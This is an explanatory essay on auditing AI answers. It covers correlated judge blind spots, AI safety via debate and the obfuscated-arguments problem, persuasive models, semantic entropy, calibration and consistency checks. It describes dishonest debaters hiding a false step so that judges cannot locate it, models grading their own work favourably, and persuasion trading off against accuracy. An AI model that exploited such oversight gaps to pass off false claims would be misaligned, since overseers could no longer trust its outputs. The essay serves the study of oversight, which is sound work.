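If each of the twelve checks had independently had a 30% chance of noticing the false claim, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about 1.4%. Either each check was much less likely than that to notice it, or the checks shared a blind spot. This is a single case, and a developer of the successful tool ran the comparison. Still, it suggests that twelve favourable reviews are much less reassuring than twelve independent opinions would be. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026),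 which presents a proof developed with GPT-5.6 Sol, is suitably cautious. It treats agreement among AI agents as grounds for further checking, and is presented as a preliminary report because no such audit can replace a human one.

### Judges with the same blind spot

Adding judges helps only with errors that at least one of them can detect. If each of four judges passes 20% of wrong proofs and their errors are independent, all four will pass only 0.16%. But if one wrong proof in ten relies on a mistake that none of them can detect, at least 10% will get through, however many similar judges the auditor adds. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they are likely to miss some of the same mistakes.

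*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and had four models judge the submissions without reference solutions. The judges credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 15, 13, 9 and 9 problems. If it solved 9, the most generous judge passed at least six wrong solutions, and if it solved 15, two judges each rejected at least six right ones. Counting votes can't show how many it solved, so Li and colleagues call their figures *judged* solve rates. They also found that some failed attempts had passed several checks of their own because all the checks contained the same mathematical error.

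All four judges were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol credited itself with seven solutions, while the other judges gave it five or six. Kimi-K3 also credited itself with seven, while the others gave it between three and five. With numbers this small, the differences could be chance, but an auditor can easily avoid the problem by not letting a model judge its own work.

How well a model can judge a solution also depends on who wrote it. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and another 224 that models had written in the role of students. The judges had the marking scheme and a reference solution. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the model-written ones. The other three judges were also worse at grading the students' answers. A vague marking scheme doesn't explain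 this, since a second human grader who marked 50 of the students' answers never differed from the first by as much as two points. When Gemini made a serious error, it was often too lenient, giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there or overlooking a gap in the logic.

An auditor with a machine-written proof might find this mildly reassuring, but the judges had reference solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model notices a mistake it would make itself. It does cast doubt on tests that mix human and machine authors. In Putnam100, the right proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones come from models, so a judge could do well partly by recognising the style. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds, OSVerify's lead over voting was about 16 points with gpt-oss-120b, down from 32 on Putnam100, and 3 points with gpt-5-mini, down from 25. The sets also differ in other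 ways, so style may not be the reason.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

In the methods described so far, the judge reads an argument that nobody defends. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei instead proposed having two models compete, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each model gives an answer, and they then take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to decide who won the last small dispute, which doesn't require being able to answer the original question.

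Irving and colleagues hoped that lying in such a game would be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a dishonest model overstates the total of an account book with 1,048,576 entries, and the judge has time to look up only one entry. The honest opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. These have to add up to the claimed total, so at least one of them must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half and asks for the totals of its two halves, and so on. After 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single entry, which the judge looks up. The opponent only has to point to a wrong figure in each round, which should be easier than inventing new figures that fit together.

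In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical time. The interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff can settle the same class of problems. In the paper's small experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, one of them lying about the digit, chose which pixels to reveal.

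### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In the account book, the honest model can always tell which half is wrong, because it can add up the entries. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, by Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes debates in which the honest model can't locate the error. A dishonest debater may break its case into many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and no one can tell which. The honest debater correctly rejects the conclusion but loses because it can't point to the false step.

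Suppose, for example, that a dishonest model claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. An honest model can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the factors, so the model can't identify a range that contains one. Here it could show the judge the test, but in a dispute about economics or medicine there may be no such test. The judge can't just side with the debater who claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could claim that about any long, sound argument.

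Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose a different game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't prove wrong, which doesn't require finding the false step.

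If neither side can tell which of a hundred steps is false, the estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being true, and the prover cannot know which estimate to challenge. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the judge has no good reason to accept the conclusion. If the steps are sound and the prover can show it, the prover challenges the estimates as too low, and the estimator has to raise them.

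Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win without much more computation than its opponent, but they have to assume that the argument is *stable*, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain of a thousand essential steps appears to fail this condition. If each step has a 99.9% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 37% chance, but if each step is certain, so is the chain. The guarantee therefore seems better suited to a case that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as a diagnosis, than to a long proof, where every step has to hold.

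### How well debate works in experiments

The early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about long stories. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who couldn't read it chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

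The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater with the right answer could usually show the judge a passage that supported it. A debater arguing about a difficult proof has no such text to quote, so the advantage that truth seemed to have with the story may not carry over.

Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate on every task, though stronger debaters improved accuracy less than in the study by Khan and colleagues. Compared with a judge that answered the question alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text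 that the judge couldn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Those mixed results matter more for auditing, because the judge can usually read all of a hard argument and still not follow it.

Later studies have tested debate under less favourable conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited people with strong opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. Their judgements of factual claims were up to about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee a stronger one, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, they estimated that debate would succeed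 51.7% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for three other kinds of oversight.

The recent tests of OSVerify include a more cooperative kind of debate, in which several models read one another's answers and revise their own. On Hard2Verify, with the same 5% limit on false alarms, voting after debate rejected 78.8% of wrong proofs, compared with 69.2% for ordinary voting. The rate rose to 84.6% when OSVerify's validator checked the errors that the debaters raised. OSVerify's own proposer reached 84.7%, so in this test debate was a good way to find errors but no better than having one model go through the proof piece by piece.

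### Persuasive models

All forms of debate depend on the judge responding more to the truth than to skilful argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. A human judge is therefore likely to face debaters more persuasive than anyone the judge has argued with before.

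An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by presenting a lot of information, which a listener can't easily check during a conversation.

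In Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the truth. Those debaters faced an opponent, and a program marked which claims were genuine. The political conversations had neither safeguard. An opponent can point out a false claim only if it can find and explain the error. When it can't, as with obfuscated arguments, the judge is in the same position as a person facing a persuasive model alone.

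An auditor who uses debate should have a program check every quotation and calculation before the judge sees it, and should run each debate a second time with the sides swapped. If the same model wins both times, the judge is probably responding to how well it argues rather than to which answer is right.

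## Asking the same question many times

An auditor can also test an answer without a second model, by asking the same model again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Even someone who didn't know that his birthday is in the autumn could tell that at least two of the answers were wrong, because they differ.

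The answers differ because the program draws tokens at random. When a fact appears often in the training text, as Einstein's birthday does, the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and repeated runs agree. When the fact appears once or never, the probability tends to spread over many plausible answers. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct, though a model can repeat a mistake.

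### Semantic entropy step by step

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed counting how many different meanings a model's answers have. Counting different wordings doesn't work well, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as two answers.

1. Ask the model the question several times. They used ten answers.
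2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another, given the question, and whether the reverse also holds. If both do, the two answers go in the same group.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group. If the developer releases token probabilities, these give the estimate. Otherwise, p is the group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, adding up over the groups.

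Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80.

Entropy is measured here in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers that all agree give 0, and ten that all differ give ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same majority as the split above, but its entropy is 0.94.

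A model that gives the same answer ten times might still answer differently on another run. If it gave other answers 26% of the time, all ten runs would still match about one time in twenty.

Errors in grouping can also distort the result. When the researchers asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the answers did not conflict. Long answers need an extra step, since two accurate biographies may mention different things. A model breaks the text into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and measures the entropy of the answers to those questions.

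Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is random guessing. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. The models, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are several generations old. Self-assessment improved with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller with newer models.

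### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one, so it would be convenient to estimate the model's uncertainty from a single run. One option is to look at the probability the model assigns to each token. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to a chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce from OpenAI.

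Once a chain of thought reaches a conclusion, the final answer mostly repeats it, so the last token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning could easily have gone another way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that chains of thought make vision-language models overconfident and change how reliable their token probabilities are.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an extreme example of the two signals disagreeing. A very small model's answer to a multiple-choice question, "D", had a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The right answer was B. The two measurements presumably used different settings, because with the same settings, a token with nearly all the probability would have come up nearly every time.

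The other option is to ask the model how confident it is. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between samples, using three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. Agreement was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The study also averaged the two signals. If seven of ten samples agree and those seven state an average confidence of 90%, the combined score is (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

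| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. The two signals overlapped least when there were few samples, which would explain why combining them helped so much there. Agreement was the weaker signal on average, but on law questions it reached 0.668 with eight samples, against 0.594 for stated confidence.

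Del and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy itself. Most of their questions were multiple-choice, where grouping answers by meaning is trivial and agreement measures nearly the same thing as semantic entropy. Their models were also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the ranking of the methods is probably more useful than the exact figures.

A model can have a high AUROC even if its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. If it states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it scores a perfect 1 despite being 98% confident in answers that are all wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently correct this overconfidence. An auditor should compare stated confidence with actual results on similar questions before treating it as a probability.

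### A set of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction makes this comparison systematic. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than a single answer with a confidence level. An auditor could calibrate it on, for example, 99 questions with known answers.

1. The auditor asks the model each question ten times and records the share of the ten answers that are right.
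2. The auditor ranks the 99 shares from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 20%.
3. For a new question, the auditor again samples ten answers and reports every answer that makes up at least 20% of them.

If the new answers split 7, 2 and 1, the set contains the first two. The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. Its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90 and meeting the cutoff. This holds however bad the model is, but with a poor model the cutoff may fall to zero, and the set then has to include every possible answer.

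The 90% is an average over all questions, so the sets could nearly always include the correct diagnosis for common diseases and usually miss it for rare ones. Chicago Booth Review's *Is ChatGPT Confident About Its Answer or Just Bluffing?* (2025) describes a version by Jungeum Kim, Sean O'Hagan and Veronika Ročková that reduces this problem by grouping questions on which the model performs similarly. They tested it on GPT-4o's diagnoses of skin conditions. For psoriasis, a common condition, the sets contained 1.77 diagnoses on average. For the rare disease pityriasis rubra pilaris, they contained every disease on the list, so they ruled nothing out.

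The guarantee depends on the new questions resembling the calibration questions. That condition can hold even when nobody knows the new answers. If a model has extracted numbers from a million PDFs, the auditor can look up a random sample by hand and calibrate on those. But for questions beyond human knowledge, the auditor can calibrate only on other questions that people have answered, and these are probably easier.

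Suppose the right answer meets the 20% cutoff on only 30% of unsolved problems. The sets would then miss it 70% of the time instead of 10%, and they would look just like sets that keep the guarantee. Calibrating on the hardest recently solved problems is better than using easy ones, but the 90% would then be an assumption. Forecasts are a partial exception because new outcomes keep arriving to check them against, though a model calibrated in a quiet year may do badly in a crisis.

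### Why models guess

It would be simpler if models said "I don't know" when they didn't. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the first stage of training works against this, even if the training text contains no errors. Consider a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test, by calling a statement true if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

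share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the test − two corrections.

Both corrections are small if each question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is calibrated. For a birthday that never appears in the training text, no method can do better on the test than a coin flip, which is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 1, so a calibrated model that names a date will almost always be wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict the training text poorly, because that text is full of dates.

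The share of training facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual grading gives no credit for it, as the exam comparison showed. A penalty for wrong answers changes that. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when

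p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it.

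Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a consistency rule, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results without a stated penalty. The percentages of wrong answers are approximate and were calculated from the published scores.

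| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with rule | Wrong, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The rule removed many more wrong answers than right ones for every model. But a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for using it, so developers have little reason to adopt it.

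Stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency rule, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. Stating a penalty in the question is useful, but an auditor shouldn't assume that every answer then meets the threshold.

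### Errors that repeat every time

The last column of the table is the most worrying for an auditor because it shows answers that were wrong even though the model had judged its two attempts consistent. These made up about 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave under the rule, and about 37% of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

More samples would catch some of these errors, but not the ones the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that four models repeated in all 15 further samples. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This is partly because the researchers chose errors on which every sample agreed, which makes the entropy close to zero. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little and so look less certain than these errors.

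Other signals also performed poorly on the same errors, although the way the errors were selected did not guarantee this. Token probabilities scored between 0.46 and 0.63. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, scoring between 0.53 and 0.75.

Across nine models from 2024 with between 1 and 72 billion weights, errors that varied from one answer to the next became much rarer as size increased, but repeated errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common. The models were answering trivia and science questions. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) also found that a "non-trivial fraction" of errors in multi-step reasoning were stable.

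Whether an error counts as repeated depends partly on the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and lower settings favour the likeliest token more strongly. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.85 and the right one 0.15. At 0.5 these become 0.97 and 0.03, and 15 samples would all be wrong about 63% of the time, compared with about 9% at a temperature of 1. Some of the repeated errors might therefore have varied at a higher setting. At a temperature of zero the program always picks the likeliest token, so an auditor learns nothing from agreement between runs.

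Agreement among a model's answers, like any verifier's approval, is weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer every time on 5% of research questions, the same wrong answer every time on 10%, and varying answers on the rest. Its unanimous answers are then right only one time in three. More samples won't improve that figure, because the model will repeat the same wrong answers.

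### Changing the wording, the language or the model

To expose a repeated error, the auditor has to change something that affects the error but not the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with systematic errors, and suggest rephrasing the question as a form of cross-examination. The auditor can then compute entropy over answers to different wordings of the question instead of repeated runs of one wording.

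The form of a question can affect whether a model answers correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so a majority vote would have been wrong. One likely cause is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and counted correctly. An auditor who suspected this cause could put spaces between the letters and see whether the answer changed.

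Asking the question in another language may help with a misconception that is common in English text but rarer in, say, Japanese. It will help less if most of the model's training text on the subject was in English, or if translations have carried the misconception into the other language. The auditor should also check that the translation hasn't changed the question.

There is better evidence for asking a model from a different family. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Asking the second model would therefore have raised doubts about many of Qwen's other repeated errors. However, the figure comes from one pair of models and from questions that people can answer. The overlap could be much larger on an unsolved problem, for the same reason that model judges share blind spots.

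If a question has only one right answer, two conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong, though not which. Agreement proves much less, even across ten wordings, three languages and four model families, because the answers may share an error whose cause none of these changes affected. Asking different questions whose answers are logically connected can expose some of these errors. Rewording can also fail to expose a lie, because a model led by an instruction or a reward to give a false answer may well give the same one in every language while that instruction or reward stays in place.

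## Asking related questions whose answers must agree

An error that a model makes every time may still contradict its answers to other questions. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. An auditor can see this without knowing anything about the team.

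Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use a similar example to introduce a general method. A consistency check has two parts, a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers. The auditor chooses them so that whenever the questions satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, a consistent model satisfies

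P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the football example, P is that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is that the first probability is no larger than the second. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The model may have overestimated Argentina's chance of winning, underestimated its chance in the group stage, or both.

### Software with no known right output

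The method comes from software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output is impractical to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. A tester can easily confirm that a proposed route exists, but not that no other route is shorter. But if all roads run both ways, the shortest distance from X to Y must equal the shortest distance from Y to X. A program that gives 34 km in one direction and 31 km in the other has a fault. The tester can also pick a place on the proposed route and ask the program for the shortest distances from X to that place and from there to Y, which must add up to the total.

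Chen and colleagues chose their follow-up tests based on the mistakes programmers tend to make. For example, a program might look up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It compares the number with the middle entry, 15, and if the number is larger, it should search from 18 onwards, but a coding error makes it start at 25. The program still correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. A tester who suspects this kind of error would next look up the neighbours of 25, and the program would fail to find either 18 or 40. Blum's checkers stop once they have accepted an answer, whereas here the tester uses a right answer to choose the next test.

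### A chess engine's conflicting ratings

Fluri and colleagues applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). No human can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but the rules of chess imply that certain positions deserve the same rating. The researchers used four such rules:

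- Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- The rating already assumes the best play, so playing the move that Leela recommends should hardly change it.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the rating.
- Exchanging White's and Black's set-ups, along with the turn to move, should not change the rating either.

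The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Rotating or reflecting the board produced about 180 differences in evaluation larger than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black. Once Black had played it, Leela cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero. A program can therefore play very well on average and still make serious errors that an amateur can recognise.

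Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also replaced random sampling of boards with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the discrepancy larger. It found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did, presumably because it selected for large ones, but it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. An auditor who finds no violations in a random sample therefore has only weak evidence that there are none.

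### Betting against a forecaster

The inconsistency of a model's forecasts can be measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading on them. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and a bettor can trade at prices equal to these probabilities. The bettor sells a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor collects $1.10, pays $1 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for a finite set of events are open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits them all.

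In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's forecasts were consistent with one another, scoring each violation from 0 to 1 and calling it strong if it was above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of pairs of an event and its negation, and on 12.5% of sets of paraphrases. The rate was 16.0% for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. It was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, to equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, strong violations fell to 2.9% on negations but rose to 17.3% on paraphrases.

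The bettor's profit of 0.1 is a crude measure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its negation also yield 0.1, since a bettor can buy both tickets for 0.9. But being wrong by 0.1 matters more near zero, where it can be the difference between 1% and 11%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine an automatic market that pays in logarithms. A trader who moves an event's probability from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if it happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative gain is a loss. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event at p and its negation at q, it is

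V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With 0.6 and 0.5, the trader moves the probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.45 and gains about 0.01 whatever the outcome. With 0.89 and 0.01, the guaranteed profit is about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. Every kind of check is now measured in the same unit, so an auditor can add up the results.

They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight models and compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score. This measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The check that best predicted accuracy was on conditional forecasts. It requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. Violations of this check had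 a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that violated it more had a slight tendency to be more accurate.

With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the error rate on MMLU, a general exam for language models. Much of the correlation may arise because stronger models do better at everything. It is also measured across forecasters, so it is little help in judging whether any particular forecast is right.

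### Tests of current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They asked how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked about 14 events and calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee at odds set by the model's answers.

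In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall slightly, 0.3833 that it would rise slightly, and 0.8167 that it would do one or the other. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells a third of a unit of the last gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

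The models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings on the two measures largely agreed (rank correlation 0.91), although some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's consistency depended heavily on how the questions were asked. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of the inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as one about a phone battery at 70%, increased the inconsistency, sometimes tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one message nearly eliminated it.

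An auditor should avoid showing a model the related questions side by side, because it can then make the numbers add up without making any of them more accurate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker test. The check doesn't require known outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to returns two, five and ten years ahead, where the average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008.

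### Writing the questions in a new field

A violation proves an error only if the relation between the questions must always hold, and relations that depend on ordinary language often have exceptions. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study of metamorphic testing for language models that collected 191 relations and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports an average violation rate of 18%, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0 to 80%. But when the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), the share that were not faults ranged from 0 to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

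An auditor in a new field could proceed as follows.

1. State the answer as a precise claim, with units, dates and a rule for settling it.
2. List relations that must hold whatever the truth is. Useful ones link an event with its opposite, a narrow event with a broader one, a total with its parts, or a forecast with the forecasts for each case it covers.
3. Consider what mistake the model is most likely to have made, and choose relations that it would break.
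4. Ask someone who knows the field to look for exceptions.
5. Put each question in a new session, without mentioning the others, and repeat it a few times.
6. Decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a violation, and make sure it exceeds the variation between repeated answers.

Suppose a model puts the chance that a shadow on the lung will prove cancerous within five years at 30%. Its figure for two years must not be higher. If the patient's smoking history is missing, the auditor can also ask how likely the patient is to be a smoker and what the cancer risk would be in each case. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the patient smokes, and a cancer risk of 40% for a smoker and 10% for a non-smoker. The overall risk should then be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, not 0.3, so at least one of the four figures is wrong. Reflecting the scan, as Fluri and colleagues reflected the chessboard,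 would be a poor test. The heart normally lies on the left, so the reflected scan would show an unusual patient.

A relation need not involve exact numbers. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making some of the criminal records worse or better. For 78 suspects, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Few lawyers would defend that pair of decisions, even though they may disagree about the right decision for any of these suspects.

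Models can help write the questions. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o combine existing forecasting questions into related sets, then had it reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation. They also had a model score how relevant the combined questions were to each other, to avoid absurd combinations such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

### Cross-examination by a second model

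An examiner model can also look for contradictions while it is asking questions. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), the examiner receives a claim and writes questions for the model that made it. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions for up to five rounds, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both roles, with different instructions for each.

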